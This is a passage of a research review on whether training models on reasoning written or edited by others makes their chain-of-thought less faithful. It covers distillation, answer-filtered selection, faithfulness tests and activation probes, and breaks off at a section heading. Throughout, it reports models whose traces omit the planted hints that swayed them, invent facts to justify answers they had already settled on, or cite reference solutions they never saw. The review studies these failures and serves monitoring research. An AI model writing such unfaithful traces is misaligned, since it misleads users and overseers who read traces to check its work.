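# Does training on rewritten reasoning make a model's stated reasoning less faithful to its computation?

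## Two ways to train reasoning, and three ways it can come apart from computation

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers now train many of these models to write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before the final answer. The trace reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, so users check it before they trust a result, and developers search it for signs of cheating. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the trace can detect a given behaviour of the model.

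Whether a trace accurately describes the model's computation may depend on how the model learned to write traces. Some models learn by imitating reasoning that another model, a person or an editor wrote. Others learn from their own attempts. The developer samples many traces, checks which ones end in the right answer, and trains the model to produce more like those. Imitation could teach a model to write something that looks like an argument without doing the computation behind it, and selecting traces by their answers doesn't check the argument.

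### What the written steps do

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) told a model that 30% of Huhulians (an invented people) own at least one TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four, then asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model wrote that it needed 24% of 30%, calculated 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, converted this to 7.2%, and chose the matching option.

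A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before producing a token. Writing out intermediate results lets it carry out more steps in total, because each later pass can read the earlier tokens. Once "0.072" is written, the pass that produces "7.2%" can read that number instead of repeating the multiplication. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each intermediate token to a recurrent state, which is memory passed from one step to the next.

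*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a formal version of this idea. Without a trace, transformers of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. They cannot, for example, decide whether every string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, and an internal width that grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. The theorem concerns what some setting of the weights could do, not what a trained model does. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment that measured the practical effect on grade-school maths. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% after fine-tuning to answer without them. The content of the steps seems to matter, not only the extra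 forward passes, because accuracy did not rise at all when Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with a row of dots.

None of this makes the trace a report of the model's computation. The pass that writes the answer takes both the question and the trace as input, so information can get from the question to the answer without going through the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes, one from prompt to trace to answer and one directly from prompt to answer. A model that uses the direct route can still write a plausible argument in its trace. Even on the route through the trace, each pass performs a lot of internal computation and outputs only one token. Ordinary training compares text with other text, or an answer with the correct answer, but never compares the trace with that internal computation.

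### Imitation: fine-tuning on traces that someone else wrote

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) further trains a model to predict example texts token by token. The *student* is the model being trained, and the *teacher* is the model or person whose text it trains on.

1. The developer collects questions, each with a teacher's trace and final answer.
2. The student reads a question and the teacher's trace up to some token, and assigns probabilities to the next token.
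3. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss.
4. The same thing happens at every token of every example.

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability change the weights most. The same formula applies to tokens in the trace and in the answer.

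Training text is *on-policy* if the student sampled it under the conditions in which it will be used, and *off-policy* otherwise. A teacher's text is therefore off-policy for the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the standard drawback of off-policy training: the student learns in contexts that the teacher often reaches. If the student makes an early mistake in use that the teacher never makes, it reaches contexts the training data did not cover, and its errors compound.

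A *rewritten trace* is a training trace that a person or a model other than the student wrote or edited. The best-known models trained on such traces are *distilled models*, which are students that developers fine-tuned on the traces of a stronger reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released several alongside its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the students built on Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek reported that its distilled models outperformed small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning, which partly explains why the method is popular.

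### Selection: training on the student's own successes

The alternative, *on-policy selection*, is to sample the student's own traces and reinforce those that pass a test, usually for a correct final answer.

Its simplest form is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, so that the models could write traces. They then sampled 100 traces per question, threw out any with a wrong answer or a calculation that failed a check in Python, and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining traces and the original worked solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct traces per question, but only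 about 5 were distinct. Its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Even this textbook case is a mixture, since the original worked solutions stay in the data. Yuan and colleagues also pooled traces from several models, which brought the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 49.3% but made much of the text off-policy for any one student. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines "rejection fine-tuning" as a procedure in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes all the candidates, so the name of a method doesn't reliably indicate who wrote the traces.

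*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the one-off filter with a score that updates the student as it goes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The reward is a fixed positive number if a program can confirm the answer, and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a large and unusually clean example in a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with no supervised fine-tuning first. For each question the student wrote 16 outputs, and a set of rules scored each one for its final answer and its format. Training then compared every output with its group:

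advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and we ignore the format score, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of right outputs more probable and those of wrong outputs less probable. A pointless sentence in a right output gets the same credit as the sentence that led to the answer. If all 16 outputs are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek rewarded correctness and format "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", and R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

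To train the released R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of readable traces and fine-tuned on them, then ran reinforcement learning, then sampled and filtered outputs for another round of fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning again. It also added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which acts on the trace directly. Released models therefore rarely allow a clean comparison between two training methods.

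*On-policy distillation* sits between imitation and selection. The student writes the trace, and a teacher then scores every token of it. The penalty on a token is log p(student) − log p(teacher), the gap between the log-probabilities that the two models gave to it. If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3. Thinking Machines classify the methods by who samples the text and how much feedback it gets:

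| Method | Who samples the trace | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually a teacher | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | Once per output |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Every token |

Thinking Machines illustrate the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as a plain sum. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. So this kind of scoring favours answers that follow from the trace, whether or not they are right. Developers can add a correctness check, as in the training software described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), which subtracts the teacher's penalty from each token's reinforcement-learning advantage. According to *DIAL-OPD*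 (2026), on-policy distillation was a standard component of the training that follows pretraining by October 2026.

### Who wrote the trace, and what the writer knew

Arguments about rewritten traces tend to conflate who wrote the trace with what information the writer had that the student will not have in use. A writer is *answer-blind* if it wrote the trace without being given the correct answer, and *answer-shown* if it was given the answer.

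Whether the student wrote a trace is a separate question from whether the writer had seen the answer. A student can write traces for itself after seeing the answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a hint step in which a model that has failed a question is shown the answer and writes a trace towards it. Such a trace is off-policy even though the student wrote it, because the model won't have the hint when it is used. A teacher can also write traces without seeing the answer, as R1 did when it solved problems whose solutions were later used to train the distilled models.

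| | Answer-blind writer | Answer-shown writer |
|---|---|---|
| **The student wrote it** | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the student's own samples (Yuan and colleagues) | The hint step of STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) |
| **Someone else wrote or edited it** | R1's traces as training text for DeepSeek's distilled models | Steps that a hand-made template fills in from a known solution |

Rejection sampling and editing do not fit neatly into these cells. In rejection sampling, the writer does not see the answer, but the filter uses it to select traces, so the answer affects which traces are kept but not what each one says. For editing, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, had a small student model write a trace and a larger model condense it, cutting about 93% of the length. The larger model never saw the correct answer and was instructed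 not to add new information. But it did see the conclusion of the student's draft, so it could remove steps that weren't needed to reach it. The student cannot do this while it is still writing.

Making the writer answer-blind also removes only one of the advantages it may have over the student. A larger teacher may have memorised facts that the student lacks, or may do a multiplication in one pass that takes the student five lines, so its traces can skip steps that the student needs.

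### Reliance, disclosure and consistency

Researchers usually call a trace faithful if, in a definition that Lanham and colleagues quote, it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can check this directly, because there is no independent, readable record of the reasoning process to hold the trace against. Lanham and colleagues name that as the key limitation of their own work. What researchers can do is look for narrower symptoms. *Decoupling* here means a gap between the stated reasoning and the computation that produced the answer, and it can show up as a failure of any of these:

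- *Reliance*: the answer depends on the trace, so cutting or altering the trace changes the answer.
- *Disclosure*: the trace mentions the influences that changed the answer.
- *Consistency*: the answer follows from the contents of the trace, with no unexplained switch.

Jia and colleagues use a related set of properties. Their "necessity" is close to reliance, their "completeness" is close to disclosure, and their "sufficiency" means that the trace contains enough to determine the answer. They stress that the properties are logically independent, so a trace can have one and lack the others.

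#### Testing reliance

The standard tests come from Lanham and colleagues, who sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after the first sentence, after the second and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the answer is the same however early they cut, the rest of the trace did not affect the answer. In another version, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

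The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. Greater reliance on the trace didn't always come with a large gain in accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil-service exam, ranked second for reliance, yet traces added only about one point of accuracy there. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the one with 175 billion did.

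A model can score low on the test for a benign reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) considers a capable model that could answer an easy question immediately, but is given a scratchpad containing a planted mistake. The model has to ignore the scratchpad to answer correctly. Most people would want it to do that, but doing so lowers its score.

High scores can also mislead. Worked solutions in the common maths datasets end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the final third of such solutions, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong last line. Accuracy dropped to zero or near zero at around 7 billion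 parameters, though a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. On smaller models, then, a corruption test can measure where the answer is printed. Garcia recommends checking the format first, and also checking how often the model is right with no reasoning trace, since corruption won't affect a model that can answer from the question alone.

The position of the cut matters for another reason. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model typically shifts from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer during its reasoning, often within a single step and well before the trace ends. The steps after that shift don't change the answer's probability, so a single reliance score for the trace averages steps that affect the answer with steps that don't.

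#### Testing disclosure

The planted-hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased the worked examples in a prompt towards a particular answer. The models followed the bias in their answers but gave other reasons in their traces.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a current version of this test. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and then asks again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a random option the model did not choose. Only cases where the model switches to B count, and for these a second model judges whether the trace mentions the hint in substance. Across three datasets, three models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the switched answers had traces that did not mention the hint in substance.

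Zaman and Srivastava object to the usual conclusion from such figures. They argue that a trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it can leave something out without misreporting it. To separate omission from misreporting, they sampled repeatedly and measured how often at least one trace disclosed the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, one model reached nearly 90% and the other two stayed under 50%. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, extra samples barely helped. This is a good argument about what the models can write, but it is less reassuring for monitoring, because someone who reads one trace doesn't see the other fifteen.

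There may also be no single place where the reasoning should mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many unremarkable sentences. The test also covers only the influences that a tester thought to plant. It cannot replace a test of reliance, because Zaman and Srivastava found many traces that failed on disclosure but passed on reliance.

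#### Testing consistency

A person or a judge model can check consistency without any intervention, by reading the trace and asking whether the answer follows. Cox and colleagues ask a judge whether every premise is true and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. They call it *non-entailment* when the premises are true but don't support the conclusion, and *confabulation* when a premise is false but the conclusion does follow. Non-entailment is a failure of consistency, as is a trace with both faults, but confabulation is not.

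The main weakness of the check is that confabulation passes it. A model that settles on an answer and then invents support for it can look perfectly consistent. In one of their examples, the trace contains the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and the final answer follows from it. A trace can also pass trivially. Traces almost always state the final answer in their closing sentences, as Lanham and colleagues note, so a checker that looks only at the end is comparing the answer with a restatement of it.

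### One problem, different verdicts

The TV problem shows how the tests can disagree. The options were 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%, and the model originally chose 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then planted a mistake in the second sentence, changing the share of TV owners with four or more TVs from 24% to 20%. The model continued from there, writing that 20% of 30% is 6% and that the correct answer was "therefore" 4.67%.

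The trace passes on reliance because changing it changed the model's answer from 7.2% to 4.67%. It fails on consistency because the arithmetic gives 6%, which is not among the options, and nothing in the text explains the step from 6% to 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as the model picking the option closest to the computed figure, but 7.2% is slightly closer (1.2 points away, against 1.33).

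A made-up variation gives the opposite pattern. Suppose the prompt also mentions that a professor guessed 15.6%, and the model writes, "30% own a TV, 52% of those own at least four, 0.52 × 0.3 = 15.6%." The trace passes on consistency because the answer follows from it. It fails on disclosure because the model never mentions the professor who supplied the number. The only clue is the 52%, which a reader would notice only by checking the trace against the question.

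### What probes of internal activity add

All of these tests use only text. Researchers can also look inside the model with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict something such as the eventual answer. If the probe succeeds at a certain point in the text, the information was present in the model by then. Probes can therefore help show whether the model had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, which text alone cannot settle.

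Cox and colleagues found that it often did. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question, and placed the probe on the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.99 or higher in nearly every model for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. They then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The traces changed to fit the new answer, sometimes with invented facts like the one about Messi.

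*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained specifically to reason. A probe could decode the decision to call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of the trace, and steering flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. But when Cox and colleagues tried steering a reasoning model, few answers flipped.

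Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached the opposite conclusion on arithmetic. Given a problem such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, the model writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. They trained a separate probe for every position and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace identified the value of A, a single digit, 17.9% of the time. During the trace, accuracy reached 100%. Eight other models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from a different problem. Replacing activations in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing those in the question after the trace was written did not.

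Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction, where traces improved accuracy most. A trace raised their largest model's accuracy on those problems from 65% to 90% but did not improve it on the social questions. Models seem to settle on an answer early when they can work it out early. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on the easiest problem in Kudo and colleagues' set, A = 1 + B with B = 2, the probes reached only 35.8% before the trace, and a model of this size can presumably add 1 and 2 in a single pass. The worked examples in the prompt all leave the sum until the trace, and the model may have copied them.

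A model can also settle on its answer early and still write a trace that is accurate and looks honest. For example, it could settle on 7.2% at once and then write out the correct multiplication. Reliance on the trace would then be low.

Probes have their own confound, because a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) isolated this confound. On puzzles with several candidate answers, the probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, and at 85.7% one token before. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, while accuracy for the final answer was barely above chance.

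This objection applies more to Kudo and colleagues, whose probes improve a few tokens before each number appears in the text, as they would if they were detecting the coming digit. Their overwriting experiments are better evidence. The objection is weaker against Cox and colleagues, who placed their probe where the next word starts an argument rather than an answer. The confound also does not appear in every setting. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with its reasoning mode on, they could read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They could not tell why the order had reversed, because the model, the task and the type of probe had all changed at once.

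## The theoretical argument: what imitation and selection each do to a model's reasoning

None of these tests explains why training would make a trace less faithful to the computation. The main theoretical argument against imitation starts from the premise that the writer of the trace had information that the student lacks.

### Copying a writer who knows more

Suppose the answer to a maths question is either 17 or 23, and the student cannot tell which. A writer who has seen the answer opens with "try 17" when it is 17 and "try 23" when it is 23. Call the writer's extra knowledge z. Each token of the trace comes from P(token | question, text so far, z), but the student must use a single set of probabilities that doesn't depend on z.

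The best it can do is fit the writer's probabilities averaged over z. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this and also work out how much loss remains once the student has done so. The remainder is the conditional mutual information between the token and z, which is how much the token would reveal about z to someone who had already read the question and the text so far. In the example, the student gives each opening a probability of one half, and the remaining loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

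The student's uncertainty at this point is appropriate, but the next sentence introduces a problem. In the training data, "try 17" always comes before a successful check, because the writer tried 17 only when it was right. The student therefore learns that "17 works" follows "try 17". In use, it picks one of the two openings at random and then states that the number works, with the same confidence whether or not it does.

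*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out the prize's location, and it correctly gives each box a 1/2 probability of holding the prize. But once the model has picked a box, it predicts the prize with probability 1, because the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings. The correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. They propose treating the model's past actions as interventions, which carry no information about the prize's location, and updating only on observations from the environment.

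The error can last a long time. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a five-lever game in which the expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time. In one run, a model that treated its own choices as evidence pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best. Neither more data nor a more expressive model removes the bias. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the same problem in models that imitate people, because the person may know more than the model.

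Reasoning traces differ from the boxes in that the student gets no outside feedback after writing "try 17". The closest thing to an observation is a check the student can actually carry out, such as substituting 17 into the equation. If it does this correctly, it can notice that 17 fails and move on to 23. So the harm should be greatest where the student cannot verify what it has written.

Calling the answer hidden is also problematic, because a maths question determines its own answer. Someone with unlimited ability could work out z from the question, and the mutual information between the token and the answer would then be zero. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar decomposition of the loss in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They respond that a question usually has many valid solutions, and that the writer's information counts as uncertain if the student can neither see it nor derive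 it. This seems reasonable, but it makes "hidden" depend on the student's ability. They also hold that an ordinary teacher creates no such gap because it sees the same input as the student. That is true of the formula, but a fact that a large teacher has memorised is as inaccessible to a small student as an answer key. This concern motivates the research on unknown facts and hallucination.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of methods that give a teacher extra information, ranks the final answer as the riskiest information to give. The student cannot reconstruct the answer, and a teacher that already has it reasons without hesitation, so its traces are likely to lack the false starts and checks the student would need.

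*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The student writes a string of random bits and passes only if they are all the same, which happens one time in 512 with ten bits. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's string in advance and repeats it in every position, so it always passes. But averaged over the two values of that bit, the teacher's next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just like the student's, so the training update is zero.

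The hidden-information argument predicts that a model's answer can depend on a trace that misrepresents why the model made a choice. In the 17-or-23 example, the answer relies on the trace, because changing "try 17" to "try 23" changes the answer. The trace is also consistent, but it misleads a reader about why the model chose 17, because it presents a random guess as a finding.

### How far selection moves the student

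Selection has no outside writer, so the thing to work out is how far the filter shifts the student's own distribution. Let p(trace) be the probability that the student writes a given trace, including the answer, and let s be the pass rate, the share of its samples with the right answer. Keeping only the right ones gives a new distribution:

q(trace) = p(trace) × 1[correct] ÷ s

Here 1[correct] equals 1 for a trace with the right answer and 0 for any other, and dividing by s makes the probabilities sum to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p, is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. Every trace that passes the filter has q/p = 1/s, so the average is log(1/s). At a pass rate of s = 0.25, that is 1.39 nats for the whole trace, regardless of its length.

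A teacher's text can differ from the student's at every token, and the differences add up. If they average 0.2 nats per token (an illustrative figure), they total 400 nats over 2,000 tokens.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the filtered distribution is the closest distribution to the student that contains only right answers. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent. The second proof requires the set of representable distributions to be convex, which is not generally true of neural networks. Imitation has no such pull towards the starting model, so the supplied text determines where the model ends up.

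The training text matters more here than the algorithm. In a small image-labelling task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions, then trained on it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot less of an earlier task than one trained by reinforcement learning. The samples may need to be regenerated during training, though. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning only on samples from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting, while generating new samples at every epoch reduced it substantially.

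Both papers measure forgetting, so any conclusion about faithfulness is an inference from their results. The filter keeps only traces the student could have written anyway, so training doesn't require steps the student cannot perform. The formula for q also limits how fast any habit can spread. If a habit appears in 5% of the student's traces and the pass rate is 0.25, it can appear in at most 20% of the kept traces.

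If the student often settles on an answer before it writes anything, as Cox and colleagues found on easy questions, a filter that stays close to the student will mostly preserve that behavior. A low KL divergence also doesn't guarantee similar computation, because it compares only the text, and two networks can write nearly the same text by different computations.

### When selection favours the shortcut

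The filter can also make traces less faithful. Suppose a student writes 100 traces for questions of some type. In 20 of them it derives the answer step by step, and 60% of those answers are right. In the other 80 it gets the answer by a shortcut, such as recognising a familiar kind of question, and writes a trace that played no part in producing the answer. The filter's effect depends on how often the shortcut is right.

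| | Shortcut right 20% of the time | Shortcut right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Derived traces that pass | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Decorative traces that pass | 16 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Derived share before selection | 20% | 20% |
| Derived share after selection | 43% | 14% |

Reinforcement learning pushes in the same directions. If we treat the 100 traces as one group and apply DeepSeek's advantage formula, derived traces get an average advantage of +0.71 with the poor shortcut and −0.65 with the good one. The effect compounds because each round of selection multiplies the ratio of derived to decorative traces by the ratio of their success rates, which is 3 with the poor shortcut and 2/3 with the good one. If those rates stay the same on new questions, a second round takes the derived share to 69% with the poor shortcut and 10% with the good one.

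Let α be the chance that a correct trace reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an incorrect trace does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if α is larger than β, rewarding only the answer makes correct traces more probable on average. If α is smaller than β, the same algebra shows that correct traces become less probable on average. Wen and colleagues assume that α is larger, on the grounds that pretraining gives models strong logical priors.

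The assumption seems safe on hard problems, where a bad argument rarely produces the right number. But a trace that is "correct" in their sense, meaning logically accurate and complete, can still be a derivation of an answer that the model had already settled on. Decoupling concerns the difference between traces that produce the answer and traces written to fit it, and there is no general reason for the first kind to be right more often. When the student can answer a question at once, answering without relying on the trace almost always works.

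### Exposure bias, and what on-policy distillation changes

Imitation has another weakness, which doesn't depend on what the writer knew. The student's early mistakes compound, as Thinking Machines describe. This is usually called *exposure bias*, because training exposes the student only to the teacher's *prefixes* (the text up to a given token) and not to its own. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step the student has a 1% chance of straying from the kind of text its training covered, and that it never learned how to get back. By step 100, it will have strayed in 63% of traces.

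Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, measured the problem in models whose weights they had compressed to fewer than three bits each. They first trained a compressed model with 0.6 billion parameters to match a full-precision teacher on fixed texts. On 200 competition maths problems, 70% of its outputs ended in repetition, compared with 12% for the uncompressed original. The figure fell to 17% after they switched to on-policy distillation, but they also rewarded right answers at that stage, so the on-policy text may not explain the whole drop.

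Looping is a failure of competence rather than faithfulness. The link from exposure bias to decoupling is more speculative. A student model whose reasoning has become incoherent still has to give an answer. It may give the one it would have given with no trace, and then the answer won't follow from the text.

On-policy distillation directly addresses exposure bias because the teacher scores the student's own text, but the teacher then has to score prefixes that it would never have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. For two teachers, they compared each teacher's predictions on a student's traces with its predictions on its own traces, and the difference grew as the traces got longer. On poor prefixes, the teacher mostly gives the student's tokens low scores without indicating a better continuation. To fix this, they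 propose a new kind of rewritten trace that keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it.

On-policy sampling does not solve the hidden-information problem if the teacher is given the answer. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the same model serves as student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes a trace. The teacher, which is also given a reference solution, scores that trace token by token. Yang and colleagues found that models trained this way began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in their input, and did so more often as training went on.

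Yang and colleagues don't quite prove that this has to happen. The leftover loss doesn't depend on the student's weights, so the average update is the same as it would be with the ideal, averaged teacher. They argue that each update still carries noise from one particular solution, and that this noise doesn't shrink and gradually leads the student to store links between questions and their solutions. Their measurements fit this argument. The gap between teacher and student kept shrinking when the teacher saw only the question, but with the informed teacher it stopped shrinking after a few steps.

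Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter student's traces partway through and let the model continue with or without the reference solution. The solution raised the success rate from 37% to 77% on traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer, but only from 95% to 99% on traces that had ended correctly. A teacher that sees the solution therefore has much less of an advantage on traces that pass the answer check, which suggests that selection could remove much of the hidden-information problem from distillation.

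An earlier result that seems to favour on-policy training more strongly does not carry over to ordinary reasoning traces. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proves that on-policy imitation can eventually match an expert who has hidden information, in settings where off-policy imitation may stick to its first guess. But the proof requires that the learner can recover from early mistakes and that feedback gradually reveals the hidden information. A student writing out a solution gets no feedback beyond its own checks.

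### The argument that imitation can match on-policy distillation

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from poorly tuned baselines. They also show why exposure bias need not do serious harm. Let L be the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution over whole traces to the student's. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's unfiltered samples minimises L plus a constant. The share of traces with any given yes-or-no property, such as a correct answer, differs between teacher and student by at most √(L/2), even when the student continues its own prefixes.

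If L is 0.02 nats, for example, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, regardless of the trace's length. Once L reaches 2 nats, the bound no longer rules out any difference. Over 2,000 tokens, that is an average of only 0.001 nats per token. A student that starts 400 nats from its teacher would have to close nearly all of that gap before the bound limited the difference in success rates.

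Xie and colleagues' main experiments make this easier, because they trained each teacher from the student's own starting checkpoint. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation transferred similar shares of the teachers' gains. On the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took about 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours of training. They then paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers. On a set of agent tasks, fine-tuning on the teachers' text recovered 99.3% of their gains, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But the fine-tuned student lost an average of 14.8 points on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 3.3 for the on-policy student. Distance from the teacher still hurt the student, but on tasks it wasn't learning.

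These experiments measure accuracy, but the bound covers any property visible in the text. On the kinds of prompt that the training covered, it would also apply to whether the answer follows from the trace and whether the trace mentions a hint. A student that matched its teacher's distribution would be about as consistent as the teacher. The bound does not cover how much the model's answer relies on the trace. Tests of reliance cut or corrupt the trace, which creates prefixes that neither model would normally write, and two models with nearly identical outputs can respond differently to those prefixes.

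### Text from someone else can still do work

A student model may still use a reasoning trace that someone else wrote, though critics of imitation often assume that it won't. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 from the question alone, so its loss on the answer token is 1.39. If the teacher's trace derives the answer, a student that uses the trace might reach 0.99, which lowers the loss to 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore makes the student rely more on the trace, especially where it is weakest without it. If the student already gives the right answer 0.99 from the question alone, the loss is nearly the same with or without the trace, so fine-tuning barely favours either.

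A weak student that has imitated a strong teacher may rely heavily on its own trace, even if the trace contains steps the student cannot justify. Heavy reliance doesn't prove good reasoning, because the student may only be copying a number from the last line, as Garcia's corruption tests showed for smaller models. Selection can reduce this reliance. As a student gets better at a type of question, its direct guesses become more reliable, so checking answers favours real derivations less.

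### Predictions that the evidence can test

The arguments lead to different predictions, and some of them conflict:

- If hidden information does the damage, traces from an answer-shown writer should cause more decoupling than traces from the same writer working answer-blind. The difference should be largest on questions that the student cannot solve or check.
- If distance from the student does the damage, another model's traces should cause decoupling even when the writer was answer-blind and every step is within the student's ability. Rewording a trace in the student's own style should then help.
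- Imitation should produce confident, unsupported steps more readily than ignored ones. In students that cannot answer directly, reliance should stay the same or rise.
- Selection by answers should increase real derivation where shortcuts usually fail, and reduce reliance on the trace where the student can already answer without it. An average over easy and hard questions could hide both effects.
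- On-policy distillation should reduce exposure bias whoever the teacher is, but it should avoid unsupported steps only if the teacher knows nothing that is out of the student's reach.

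## Evidence from fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

The hidden-information argument is easiest to test on questions that need no reasoning trace. Suppose the training data include a question about where an obscure village is, with an answer that the writer knows but the student model has not learned. If imitation can teach a model to assert things without grounds, it should do so here. Researchers have studied this case for several years as a cause of *hallucination*, which means fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

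### The conjecture of 2023

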